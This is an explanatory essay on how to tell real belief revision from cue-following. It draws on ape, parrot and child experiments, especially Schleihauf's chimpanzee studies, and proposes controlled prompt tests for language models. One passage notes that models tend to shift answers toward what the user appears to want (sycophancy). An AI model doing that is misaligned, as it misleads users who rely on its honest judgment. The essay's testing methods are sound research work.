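# Testing whether language models update on evidence: methods from animal and child psychology

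## Updating on evidence and following a cue

Belief revision is a change in what a subject takes to be true, made because of evidence and in proportion to its strength. Cue-following is a response to a feature that usually accompanies the right answer, regardless of what that feature indicates in the case at hand. The two can produce the same behavior, so psychologists who study apes, other animals and young children have developed experimental controls to tell them apart. The same problem arises with large language models. When a model changes its answer after reading something new, it may be responding to the new information or to something that merely came along with it.

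### The rattling cup

An experimenter hides food in one of two identical cups while a screen blocks the ape's view. She removes the screen, shakes the cup with the food so that it rattles, puts it down and lets the ape point to a cup. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* describes a version with 12 trials, in which she shakes the cup three times. The food is in the left cup on six trials and in the right cup on the other six, so an ape that always picks the same side does no better than chance.

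The animal may believe that there is food in the cup, because something solid inside must have made the noise, or it may have a habit of picking things that rattle. Both accounts predict the same choice on all 12 trials, so another hundred trials of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. The animal might also have an even simpler habit of picking whichever container the experimenter shook, a possibility that *Comparative cognition in three understudied ungulate species* raises for bison, buffalos and giraffes.

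Call (2004), in *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes*, ran the task with 30 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans and included trials on which these accounts predict different choices. On some of these trials, the experimenter shook only the empty cup, which made no sound. An ape that picks rattling cups would have to guess, and an ape that picks shaken cups would choose the empty one. But an ape that connects the noise with the food could infer that the silent cup is empty and the food is in the other one. As a group, the apes chose the other cup. Further tests found no general attraction to noisy cups and no sign that the apes had learned the sound as a cue during the study, and Call concluded that they understood that the food caused the noise. The result applies more to the group than to each ape, since only nine individuals beat chance both when they saw the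 food and when they heard it.

Trials like these are control conditions, which keep the suspected cue and change the evidence, or keep the evidence and change the cue. In *Grey parrots use inferential reasoning based on acoustic cues alone*, Schloegl, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) tested six parrots using small loudspeakers hidden in the experimenter's sleeves. When she shook a container and the speaker on that side played a recorded rattle, the parrots preferred that container. When the recording played while she held both containers still, they had no preference. The noise was the same both times, but food could have caused it only when the container was shaken. In an earlier experiment that Schloegl and colleagues cite, dogs followed the noise even when it came from a phone ringing in a container that nobody had shaken.

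According to *Inferring Unseen Causes* (Civelek, Call and Seed, 2020), critics of Call's study replied that the apes could have learned shaking plus rattling as a single combined cue. Schloegl and colleagues concede that their parrots might have learned such a rule within the first trial. Civelek and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by keeping the same sights and sounds and changing only their order. The subject saw a ball drop into a forked tube that led to two cups, and a ding or a clack indicated which cup it was in. The sound came after the drop in one condition, so that the ball could plausibly have caused it, and before the drop in the other. It predicted the cup equally well in both, so a subject that merely associates sounds with cups should do as well in one as in the other. Four-year-olds found the ball 62% of the time when the sound came after the drop, but only 50%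 of the time, or at chance, when it came before. Chimpanzees stayed at chance in both conditions. They may be unable to reason about unseen causes, or they may just struggle to learn from differences between sounds, so the dispute remains open, at least for apes.

### Overriding and undermining defeaters

Counterevidence is evidence that favours an alternative to the subject's current belief. Philosophers use the broader term "defeater" for anything that takes away or weakens a belief's justification. *Nonverbal Rationality?* (Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues, 2025) illustrates two kinds with apples in a cupboard. You look in, see apples, and believe there are apples in the cupboard. If you go back later and see none, you have an overriding defeater, which is evidence that the belief is false. If instead you discover that someone put a hallucinogenic pill in your morning coffee, you have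 an undermining defeater, which removes the support for the belief without showing it to be false.

Philosophers who follow John Pollock mostly use the terms "rebutting" and "undercutting" for the same distinction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of a visitor to a factory who sees red-looking widgets on an assembly line and then hears from the superintendent that red lights are shining on them. This undercuts the visitor's reason to think the widgets are red, without giving any reason to think they are another colour.

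With the cups, an ape that looks into its chosen cup and finds it empty has an overriding defeater and should switch. An ape that learns that a stone made the rattle has only an undermining defeater and, without other evidence, has no reason to prefer either cup. A subject that switches whenever anything discouraging happens will therefore look rational when the cup is empty, but not when it learns about the stone, because it will switch without a reason to prefer the other cup.

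### How far a clue should move a belief

If revision has to be in proportion to the evidence, a tester needs some measure of how strong the evidence is. The usual one is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives from the definition of conditional probability:

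posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Suppose the food is equally likely to be in the left or the right cup, so the prior odds are 1:1. Then a clue arrives that is three times as probable if the food is on the left as if it is on the right. The posterior odds for the left cup are 3:1, which is a probability of 3/(3+1) = 0.75.

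A subject's choice depends on its starting odds as well as on the clue. A subject that began with odds of 1:4 for the left cup would move to 3:4, a probability of about 0.43. It would have updated correctly but would still pick the right-hand cup, so a tester who recorded only choices would see no change. People who disagree about the prior can still agree about the likelihood ratio, so an experimenter can set the strength of a clue without knowing what the subject believed beforehand.

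The odds form also covers the defeaters. Seeing that the left cup is empty has a likelihood ratio of zero for "the food is on the left", so the odds fall to zero. If a stone in the cup made the rattle, the rattle was just as probable without food as with it, so its likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the probability returns to its starting value of 0.5. Redundant evidence, which repeats what the subject already knows, also has a ratio of 1 and should not move the belief again. These cases can identify a cue-follower because its response stays the same size when the likelihood ratio changes.

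Two subjects' beliefs can also have the same content, meaning what they predict now, but different weight, meaning how much new evidence it takes to change them. Suppose one person has drawn 4 balls from an urn, putting each back, and seen 3 red ones, while another has drawn 1,000 and seen 750 red ones. If each estimates the chance of red next from the share of red so far, both get 0.75. If each then draws ten black balls in a row, the first person's estimate drops to 0.21 and the second's to 0.74.

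### How a language model answers

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) defines a language model, in the strict sense, as a function. The function takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. In an example from *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026), the model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Tokyo" after "The capital of France is". A chatbot runs this function in a loop. It samples a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. The probabilities come from training, in which developers fit the model to an enormous body of human writing.

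After training, a language model's weights (its internal settings) stay fixed during a conversation, so new evidence must come through the prompt, the text it receives. An ape can hear the left box rattle, but a model working with text reads a sentence reporting the rattle, and that sentence contains other cues. Its words may have appeared with one answer more often than another in the training data. That data may have included the test itself or a close variant, which researchers call contamination. The phrasing may also reveal what the user hopes to hear, and models tend to shift towards what the user appears to believe or want, a tendency known as sycophancy. Clever Hans, the horse whose owner unknowingly signalled the answers to him, is an earlier example of a similar problem.

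A tester infers a belief from a response, called the readout, which can be a choice, a stated probability, the probability of the next token, or an action. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured its effect on two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, they sampled five separate pieces of reasoning and asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. The piece of reasoning the model had already written accounted for roughly half of the variation in its answers to a given case. Katz cautions, based on earlier studies, that such reasoning may be a rationalisation after the fact. Even then, the text can affect the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it.

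Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes, because a subject may have an ability (competence) that it doesn't show under the demands of one task (performance). Dogs once seemed unable to keep track of a hidden object that moved inside a container, but later research found that the container itself was distracting them, as *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) recounts. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a limit of perception, because the model may receive the word as three tokens ("str", "aw" and "berry") without direct access to the letters. A model that doesn't update on evidence may likewise have failed because of something in the format of the test.

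### What "truly updates" could mean

In the least demanding sense, a subject truly updates if its answers move in the right direction and by about the right amount, and stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Animal researchers use the word "functional" for claims that are only about the pattern of responses. For example, adult meerkats injure prey before giving it to young pups, and do so less as the pups grow. Researchers call this functional teaching because most definitions of teaching require the teacher to represent what the pupil knows, and nobody has shown that meerkats do. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* recommends the same convention for language models, under which a model that passes a well-controlled updating test shows functional belief revision.

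In a stricter sense, updating on evidence requires the right internal process, in which the evidence changes the answer because of what it shows. The same position paper describes a 1967 experiment in which chimpanzees learned to pick the image that matched a sample and got more than 90% right. Control conditions showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which image to pick when, rather than learning to match. Researchers can also look for the right process directly in a language model's internal activity. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) takes seriously the hypothesis that models represent whether sentences are true and use this in producing text.

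In the most demanding sense, updating on evidence requires awareness of one's reasons. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a series of experiments that chimpanzees weigh conflicting evidence reflectively. Hannah Schleihauf, who led the experiments, described this to ScienceAlert as being "really aware why you hold certain beliefs". Blakey and colleagues distinguish unreflective from reflective belief revision. In unreflective revision, the subject responds to relevant evidence without explicit reasoning. Even an overriding defeater can change a belief this way, as when you see that the cupboard is empty and stop believing there are apples in it. In reflective revision, the subject identifies something as its reason for the belief and assesses whether it is a good one.

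Some philosophers hold that only a creature with language can reflect on its beliefs, since reflection means being able to answer questions about why one believes something. That would put the threshold for rationality somewhere between the ages of five and seven. Blakey and colleagues argue instead that responding to an undermining defeater already involves a basic form of reflection, with or without words, because the subject must pick out the evidence behind its belief and judge that evidence likely to mislead. This argument is attractive for apes and toddlers, who cannot explain themselves, but it seems harder to apply to language models, which have learned from a vast number of human explanations and can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* also notes that adults often revise their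 beliefs without awareness, so awareness is not a fair minimum for belief revision in general.

### Whether models have beliefs at all

It may be a mistake to speak of language models as having beliefs. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a bare model has none because it only predicts sequences. Giving "Burundi" a high probability after the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is" does not amount to knowing where Burundi is, just as knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowing a fact about the world. Shanahan is nearly as doubtful about a simple chatbot built on such a model, because it cannot check its words against anything outside them. In his view, a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can update on evidence from the world.

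This objection is serious but narrower than it first appears. In his 2024 note, Shanahan explains that he was writing about the proper use of the word "belief", not about what models ultimately are. For him, the word applies most naturally when someone goes to see whether a pot is full and then acts on what they find. It fits better as systems gain the ability to take in images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot. Grzankowski and colleagues go further and argue that people may attribute beliefs to models by default, provided that "belief" is used in an undemanding sense that implies nothing about consciousness.

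Smolin and Wilder set aside the philosophical question and ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do. They borrow a definition from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They gave nine models 16 different prompts about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, from some of its answers about a case and used that number to predict the rest. For the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions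 put answers in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, such as Gemma 3 4B.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all of these figures and still refuse to call the estimate a belief. The figures also leave open whether the model updates on evidence. A model whose estimate simply followed the user's hopes could give 16 perfectly consistent answers, all based on a cue. To check for this, a tester has to change the evidence while holding the user's hopes fixed, and see whether the estimate changes. The result doesn't depend on whether the estimate counts as a belief, just as the finding that parrots were indifferent to a rattle from a motionless container doesn't depend on a theory of their minds.

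## Five chimpanzee experiments and the simpler rules they test

The apes in Call's study used a rattle to work out which cup held the food. An ape that has already chosen a cup and then meets evidence for the other one must also decide whether the new evidence is good enough to change its mind. Schleihauf and colleagues studied this in five experiments at the Ngamba Island Chimpanzee Sanctuary in Uganda. Each experiment involved between 15 and 23 chimpanzees, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

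In the basic procedure, an experimenter hides a piece of apple in one of two boxes and gives the chimpanzee a clue that points to one of them. The chimpanzee chooses a box. The experimenter then gives a second clue that points to the other box and lets the chimpanzee choose again. The researchers record whether it switches.

### Earlier work with apes

*Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues, 2022) had already provided some evidence that apes notice when new information conflicts with old. The experimenters gave 18 apes a choice between two boxes with windows in the sides. Each box held a reward, one bigger than the other. Once the ape had chosen, the experimenters turned the boxes by 90 degrees so that it saw the rewards through a second pair of windows. On some trials the two views agreed. On others, magnifying and minimising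 lenses made the reward that had looked bigger look smaller. The ape could choose again straight away or first peek into the boxes from above. Apes peeked more often when the views conflicted. Five-year-old children did too, but three-year-olds did not.

An ape could have peeked more without comparing its old belief with the new view. It might have hesitated because something looked odd, and have learned to look around whenever it hesitates. Or it might have forgotten the first view and reacted only to the latest one. O'Madagain and colleagues therefore checked which box participants looked into first. The second view was the same in both conditions, so anyone going by that view alone should have started with the same box each time. On conflicting trials, participants were more likely to start with the opposite box, which their earlier view had favoured (z = 7.93). That figure combines apes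 and children, so it doesn't show how strong the tendency was in the apes. Blakey and colleagues point out that the conflicting view is an overriding defeater, so the study doesn't show how apes respond to an undermining one.

Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose one of two cups and then offered them a smaller but certain reward in exchange. The chimpanzees accepted more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. They also changed their choices appropriately after getting information about what was in the cup they hadn't chosen. But neither study set a weak clue against a strong one, which Schleihauf and colleagues later did.

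### Strong and weak clues in both orders

In Experiment 1, the strong clue was the sight of food in one box and the weak clue was a rattle from the other. In Experiment 2, the rattle was apparently the strong clue, and the weak one was a trace of food such as crumbs. *The evolution of rationality* (Krywko, 2025) describes that pairing, and *Chimps Can Revise Beliefs When Confronted With Conflicting Evidence. Can You?* (Luntz, 2025) ranks all three kinds of clue from strongest to weakest as sight, sound and traces. Either clue could come first.

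The chimpanzees tended to keep their first choice when the strong clue came first and to switch when the weak clue came first. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk on this work, reports a significant difference between the two orders among the 15 animals in both Experiment 1 (χ²(1) = 14.03, p < .001) and Experiment 2 (χ²(1) = 20.52, p < .001).

Those statistics show that the order mattered, but not by how much. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) reports that the chimpanzees made the rational choice two or three times as often as the alternative, which works out to 67 to 75% of choices. Jan Engelmann, the senior researcher on the study, told Krywko that they made it about 80% of the time and that about 18 of 20 animals followed the expected pattern.

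Schleihauf and colleagues compared the chimpanzees' choices with a formal model of rational belief revision. The model predicts that a subject will keep its belief when the counterevidence is weaker than the original evidence and change it when the counterevidence is stronger. Emily Sanford, one of the researchers, said in a statement quoted by Luntz that the team also used computational models to see how well other reasoning strategies matched the choices. She wanted to rule out, for example, that the chimpanzees were simply following the most recent clue.

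The odds form of Bayes' rule makes the same prediction, and an example with invented numbers shows which other strategies it can be distinguished from. Suppose two boxes start out equally likely, a weak clue favours one by a likelihood ratio of 3:1, and a strong clue favours the other by 9:1. If the weak clue comes first, the odds for the box it favours are 3:1, and the strong clue then changes them to 3:9, a probability of 0.25. If the strong clue comes first, the final odds for the box it favours are 9:3, a probability of 0.75.

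The chimpanzee might instead follow the newest clue or stick with the first one. Or it might rank types of clue in a fixed order, such as sight, then sound, then crumbs, and choose the box with the highest-ranked clue. The table gives the second choice each rule predicts.

| Rule | Weak clue first, then strong | Strong clue first, then weak |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the newest clue | Switch | Switch |
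| Stick with the first clue | Stay | Stay |
| Fixed ranking of clue types | Switch | Stay |
| Bayesian weighing | Switch (second box 0.75) | Stay (first box 0.75) |

An animal that follows the newest clue switches in both orders, and one that sticks with the first clue switches in neither. A group containing both kinds would also switch equally often in the two orders. The chimpanzees didn't, so neither rule, nor a mix of the two, can explain the result.

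However, the fixed ranking makes the same predictions as Bayesian weighing without requiring any weighing. Chimpanzees could acquire such a ranking from ordinary experience, since food they can see is nearly always there, while a rattle or a few crumbs are sometimes misleading. Nautilus quotes the paper as saying that the chimpanzees "did not attribute a fixed value to each type of evidence", but the first two experiments don't establish this. The chimpanzees favored sight over the rattle in one experiment and the rattle over crumbs in the other, as they would if sight were always worth three points, sound two and crumbs one. Varying the order and strength of single clues will not distinguish these accounts, in chimpanzees or in language models.

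To tell a Bayesian from an animal that uses a fixed ranking of clues, the tester can give one box more than one clue. Suppose the first box gets two weak clues of 3:1 each, and the second box gets a single clue of 5:1. If the weak clues are independent, meaning that for a given location of the food, one clue makes the other neither more nor less likely, their ratios multiply to 9:1. The odds for the first box are then 9:5, a probability of 0.64, so a Bayesian chooses it. An animal with a fixed ranking chooses the second box, because the 5:1 clue outranks each of the 3:1 clues.

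If the second weak clue only repeats the first, a Bayesian counts it once, so the odds for the first box are 3:5 (a probability of 0.375) and the second box is the better choice. An animal that merely counts clues would choose the first box, so this test also distinguishes it from a Bayesian.

| Rule | Two independent weak clues against one 5:1 clue | The same weak clue twice against one 5:1 clue |
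|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking of clue types | Second box | Second box |
| Count the clues | First box | First box |
| Bayesian weighing | First box (0.64) | Second box (0.625) |

Experiment 4 used a comparison of this kind. Experiment 3 first asked whether chimpanzees remember the weaker clue at all.

### Removing the best box

A chimpanzee could keep track of only the best box and forget the rest, and the first two experiments would not reveal this. Experiment 3 used three boxes, one with a strong clue, one with a weak clue and one with none. In Krywko's description, the chimpanzee first heard a box rattle, which was the weak clue, and then saw food in another box through a glass pane, which was the strong one. The researchers then took away the box with the strong clue and let the chimpanzee choose between the other two.

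The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue. An animal that had kept only the box with the strongest clue in mind would have had to guess between the remaining boxes. Engelmann told Krywko that the experiment was meant to find out whether the chimpanzees think that "the food could be here, but it also could be there".

That reading goes somewhat beyond the result. An animal with a fixed ranking of clues would also choose the rattling box, because it would rank a rattle above no clue at all. So would an animal that just likes boxes that have rattled, as long as it remembers which one did. The experiment shows that the chimpanzees could still use the weaker clue after getting a stronger one. Any kind of weighing requires this, but they could do it without holding two possibilities in mind at the same time. Call's controls are relevant to the second explanation, since he found no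 general attraction to noise in his apes.

### New clues and repeated ones

Experiment 4 gave chimpanzees a weak clue for one box and a strong clue for the other, then added a second weak clue for the first box. According to Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, the experimenter rattled the first box again in one version, and in the other the chimpanzee heard a second piece of food drop into it. The chimpanzees were more likely to switch to that box after the drop than after the repeated rattle.

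A fixed ranking doesn't easily explain this result if the drop and the rattle are both weak clues, because the chimpanzees should then follow the strong clue each time. Counting clues doesn't explain it either, since the box had two clues in both versions. The result fits Bayesian weighing better than it fits either rule.

The problem with the drop is that it also adds food. With the invented ratios from before, a chimpanzee that has had one weak and one strong clue gives the original piece a 0.25 probability of being in the weak box and a 0.75 probability of being in the other. If a second piece really does fall into the weak box, the expected number of pieces there rises to 1.25. A chimpanzee that wanted as much apple as possible would therefore switch after the drop and ignore another rattle, even if it never combined two clues about the same piece. Luntz describes one of the experiments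 as a choice between strong evidence for a single treat and weak evidence for two.

A new clue about the original piece would avoid the problem, for instance if the experimenter pointed out crumbs beside the box that had rattled. But the animal might still be relying on association, adding up the different features that usually go with food. A box with a rattle and crumbs has two such features, while a box that has rattled twice has only one. An animal following that rule would get the right answer without understanding why a repeated rattle is uninformative. Losing interest in a familiar noise would also produce part of the effect.

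### The stone and the leaf

Experiment 5 tested 22 chimpanzees with undermining defeaters, in one version with sounds and another with sights. The conference abstract lists it third because the abstract leaves out Experiments 3 and 4.

In the sound version, the chimpanzee heard a box rattle and chose it. The experimenter then revealed either a stone from the box, which could have made the rattle, or a leaf, which could not. In the visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed a screen, which on defeater trials had a picture of an apple glued to it, so the "food" might have been only a picture. On control trials, the screen was fully transparent, so the chimpanzee had no new reason to doubt what it had seen.

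The chimpanzees switched to the other box significantly more often after a stone or a picture than after a leaf or a clear screen (χ² = 16.27, df = 1, p < .001). The effect didn't differ detectably between the sound and visual versions (χ² = 0.11, df = 1, p = .743). Engelmann told 404 Media that this was the most surprising result of the five and that no one had really believed the chimpanzees would do it.

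The chimpanzee should switch only if it has some reason to prefer the other box. Krywko reports that, after the rattle, the chimpanzee also saw a trail of peanuts leading to the other box. The university summary of the study by Schleihauf and colleagues likewise describes the animals turning to the next strongest evidence. Suppose the rattle favours its box by 9:1 and the peanuts favour the other by 3:1. Together they give the rattling box odds of 9:3, a probability of 0.75. If a stone explains the rattle, only the peanuts still count, so the odds fall to 1:3, a probability of 0.25, and the chimpanzee should switch. A leaf would not explain the rattle, so the probability would stay at 0.75.

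The leaf trials control for several simpler rules. On both leaf and stone trials, the experimenter returns to the chosen box, reveals an object that isn't the apple and lets the chimpanzee choose again. An animal that always switched after this would switch equally often on both kinds of trial, as would one that took a second offer as a hint that its first choice was wrong.

But the leaf doesn't rule out a learned rule such as "if you see a stone, avoid that box", because the stone appears only on the trials where switching is right. The chimpanzees may already have had this rule after years of finding that stones aren't food. Leaves are a poor match because chimpanzees do eat them. They might also have learned the rule during the experiment, if switching away from the stone box was usually rewarded. Learning during the test is a common problem in ape research. In *Orangutans and chimpanzees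 show evidence of inferring*, only one of 12 apes at first seemed able to infer the hidden properties of breadsticks. A few more succeeded in follow-up experiments, but the researchers accept that those animals may have picked up a strategy that involved no inference. Results from each animal's first trial would help, because a rule learned during the test can't explain them.

The visual version makes the learned-rule explanation less plausible, though not impossible. A rule about stones wouldn't apply to pictures, so the chimpanzees would need a separate rule for each, and one of those rules would be to avoid something that looks like an apple. Ordinary experience seems unlikely to teach them that. It would also be a strange coincidence if two unrelated habits had effects of about the same size, although a test with 22 animals could easily miss a modest difference.

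A tester could check this more directly by swapping the defeaters. The tester would let the chimpanzee see an apple clearly through a window in a box, then take a stone out of the same box. The stone doesn't explain the sight of the apple, so a chimpanzee that understands what the stone undermines should stay with the box, while one that avoids stones should leave it. Similarly, a picture of an apple doesn't explain a rattle, so a chimpanzee that understands what the picture undermines should stay if it is shown one after hearing a rattle. Each object would then be a defeater on some trials and irrelevant on others, so no simple rule about the object itself would work.

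### Did the stone undermine the rattle, or show that the box was empty?

In a footnote to *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, Niederl and Virányi (2026) also object that the evidence in Schleihauf's study overrode what the chimpanzees had seen or heard earlier, rather than merely undermining it. They refer to an unpublished manuscript for the details, so what follows is one possible version of their argument.

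A chimpanzee might assume that each box holds one thing. If the experimenter pulls out a stone, the chimpanzee can then conclude that the box holds no apple. The stone is then direct evidence about where the food is, much like looking into the box and finding it empty. The picture could work the same way if the chimpanzee sees the apple-shaped thing come away with the screen and concludes that nothing is left behind it. In the worked example, the rattling box's probability would drop to zero rather than 0.25.

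When peanuts point to the other box, the chimpanzee should switch under either interpretation of the stone, so its choices can't show which one it holds. A test without the peanuts could separate the two. A chimpanzee that takes the stone only to cancel the rattle as evidence would then have no preference and should switch about half the time, while one that takes the stone to mean "no apple here" should switch nearly every time.

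The strongest claim about the study rests mainly on the stone in Experiment 5. Engelmann conceded to Live Science that an animal can revise its beliefs "without really thinking about the evidence", which is why the first two experiments weren't enough. Cathal O'Madagain, who led the earlier study with lenses and wasn't involved in this one, told Live Science that Experiment 5 shows a kind of rationality the first two don't. But if the chimpanzee just learns from the stone that the box is empty, Experiment 5 is much more like the first two than it seems.

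### Whether the chimpanzees reflected on their reasons

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees represented the evidence explicitly and weighed it reflectively. Engelmann (2025) explains this using the "evidential relation", the causal connection between a piece of evidence and the hypothesis it supports. On this view, a chimpanzee that gives up on the rattling box knows that it chose the box because of the rattle, and understands that the stone undermines the connection between the rattle and the apple.

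Melis and Monsó (2023) make the philosophical argument behind this in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*. They argue that many animals can revise beliefs without reflection, like a gazelle that judges a waterhole safe, hears a rustle in the bushes and runs. Like Blakey and colleagues, they take responding to an undermining defeater as the key sign of reflection, because doing so involves evaluating evidence.

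Niederl and Virányi accept much of this argument but doubt that experiments have yet found an animal doing it. Their objection, which they call the Acquisition Problem, is that an animal usually learns that a kind of evidence is misleading by following it and being disappointed. Those disappointments are themselves overriding defeaters, so by the time of the test the animal may simply have learned not to follow that kind of evidence.

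Niederl and Virányi's main chimpanzee example is a 2016 experiment by Carla Krachun and colleagues, which also used lenses. Chimpanzees saw a large and a small grape go into two boxes whose lenses made the large one look small and the small one look large. After picking the large-looking grape a few times and getting the small one, they began to choose correctly. They may have realised that the grapes only seemed to have changed size. But the rule "avoid the big-looking one when it's in a box" would have worked just as well, and they had had several chances to learn it. Niederl and Virányi say that essentially the same objection arguably extends to Schleihauf's experiments. How far it extends depends on what the chimpanzees learned before and during the test. Because the two defeaters in those experiments were unlike each other, a single learned rule is a less plausible explanation there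 than it is for the grapes.

Their proposed remedy is to teach an animal separate facts and then see what it does the first time those facts apply together. An animal would learn in separate phases that there is food at the end of two tunnels, that one tunnel is opaque and the other transparent, and that the experimenter competes with it for food. It would then choose a tunnel while the experimenter watched. The opaque tunnel is better only because the experimenter is watching, so an animal that picked it on the first trial couldn't be repeating a choice that had been rewarded before.

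Even a perfect result on such a test would not show that a chimpanzee was reflecting. A short computer program could store the facts that apples rattle and that stones rattle, and apply Bayes' rule to them. On learning that there was a stone in the box, it would lower its probability that the rattle came from an apple. It would calculate only with the probabilities of apples and stones, without representing that its earlier evidence had been poor. A chimpanzee could likewise reason about what makes noises in boxes without reasoning about its own reasons. Melis and Monsó could reply that adjusting the weight given to the rattle already counts as evaluating evidence, but then "reflection" means less than it does in Schleihauf's description, being aware of why you hold a belief.

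Other researchers of animal minds have mostly been more favourable. Brian Hare of Duke University told Scientific American that the chimpanzees "knocked it out of the park" (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*), and he argues in *Chimpanzees are natural scientists* (2025) that humans and chimpanzees share the potential to revise their beliefs rationally. Christopher Krupenye of Johns Hopkins University was more guarded, saying the work "goes a long way towards suggesting" a genuine capacity for active reflection (quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Chimpanzees Weigh Evidence to Make a Smart Choice*). He told Scientific American that he was agnostic about the content of that reflection, since it's unclear how an animal without language, which might think mainly in pictures, could represent a thought like "I hear rattling, so there's probably an apple in the box".

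The evidence supports, with some confidence, the more modest conclusion that the chimpanzees responded to the relative strength of clues, remembered the weaker ones, and treated a stone differently from a leaf. Neither following the newest clue nor sticking with the first explains any of this. A fixed ranking of clues explains the first three experiments, but it would have to be combined with an effect of the amount of food to explain the fourth, and with learned or overriding cues to explain the fifth. A single capacity to weigh evidence is a simpler explanation of all five results, but each of these additions is plausible on its own. Swapping the defeaters or leaving out the peanuts would be a fairly easy way to test the most important ones.

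### Monkeys, toddlers and a competitor

Engelmann told 404 Media that his group was repeating the fifth experiment with capuchins, baboons, rhesus macaques, toddlers and older children. According to Luntz, Sanford is running similar experiments with children aged two to four. Engelmann's group has also tested whether chimpanzees take account of a competitor's evidence when the competitor picks the opposite box.

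Engelmann told Krywko that many animals would probably pass the first two experiments, but that he expected only chimpanzees, and perhaps bonobos, to pass the fourth and fifth. If the monkeys also pass those, either reflection is more widespread than he thinks or the tasks don't require it, and researchers would need the extra controls to tell which.

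## Varying the strength and order of evidence in a prompt

In the first two chimpanzee experiments, the animals got a strong clue and a weak one in both orders, but nobody could say exactly how much stronger the sight of food was than a rattling sound. With a language model, a tester can write the strength of each clue into the prompt. The tester can also erase the model's first choice before asking again, which is impossible with an ape.

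### Building the test

Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in depot A or depot B, and two scanners, North and South, each report where it is. The prompt gives each scanner's accuracy, which is the same whichever depot holds the parcel, and states that their errors are independent. A report from a scanner that is right 90% of the time favours the reported depot by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9:1. A report from one that is right 75% of the time favours the reported depot by 3:1. If the better scanner reports A and the other reports B, the odds for A are 9:3, a probability of 0.75, whichever report comes first.

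The tester then reverses the order of the reports and, separately, swaps the two accuracies.

| Reports, in order | Bayesian weighing | Follow the newest | Stick with the first | Always trust North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North (90%) reports A, South (75%) reports B | A (0.75) | B | A | A |
| South (75%) reports B, North (90%) reports A | A (0.75) | A | B | A |
| North (75%) reports A, South (90%) reports B | B (0.75) | B | A | A |
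| South (90%) reports B, North (75%) reports A | B (0.75) | A | B | A |

Each of the simple rules gets two of the four right. Reversing the order shows whether a model follows the newest or the first report, and swapping the accuracies shows whether it uses a fixed ranking of sources, which the first two chimpanzee experiments couldn't detect.

North reports A in all four versions, so a model that favours the letter A would give the same answers as one that follows North's reports. Four more versions, in which North reports B and South reports A, can distinguish the two. The tester should also vary which depot comes first in the question, in case the model favours an answer because of its place in the list.

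A model can still get every answer right by picking the depot with the higher percentage next to it. To detect this shortcut, the tester can give each alarm's hit rate and false-alarm rate instead of a single accuracy. For example, the alarm at depot A might sound 90% of the time when the parcel is there and 60% of the time when it isn't. The alarm at depot B might sound 30% of the time when the parcel is there and 5% of the time when it isn't. If both sound, the first favours A by only 1.5:1 and the second favours B by 6:1. The probability of A is therefore 0.2, but a model that goes by the biggest number will choose A.

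Some clues should also be relevant but too weak to change the answer. A model that has a 9:1 report for B and then gets a 3:1 report for A should lower its probability for B from 0.9 to 0.75 but still answer B. A model that yields to any objection will switch to A. An irrelevant sentence of the same length, perhaps about the weather at depot A, reveals a model that changes its estimate whenever it gets new text. The tester needs to ask for a probability because the answer alone would not show the drop in confidence.

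An advantage of the scanner problem is that strong and weak clues differ only in a number. In more natural text, the strong clue may also be longer or more vivid. The words that introduce a clue can matter too. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compares the same information after "Here is something else you learned" and after "Someone said that". A sensible reader would give hearsay less weight, so a tester must either keep the introduction constant or count it as part of the clue's strength.

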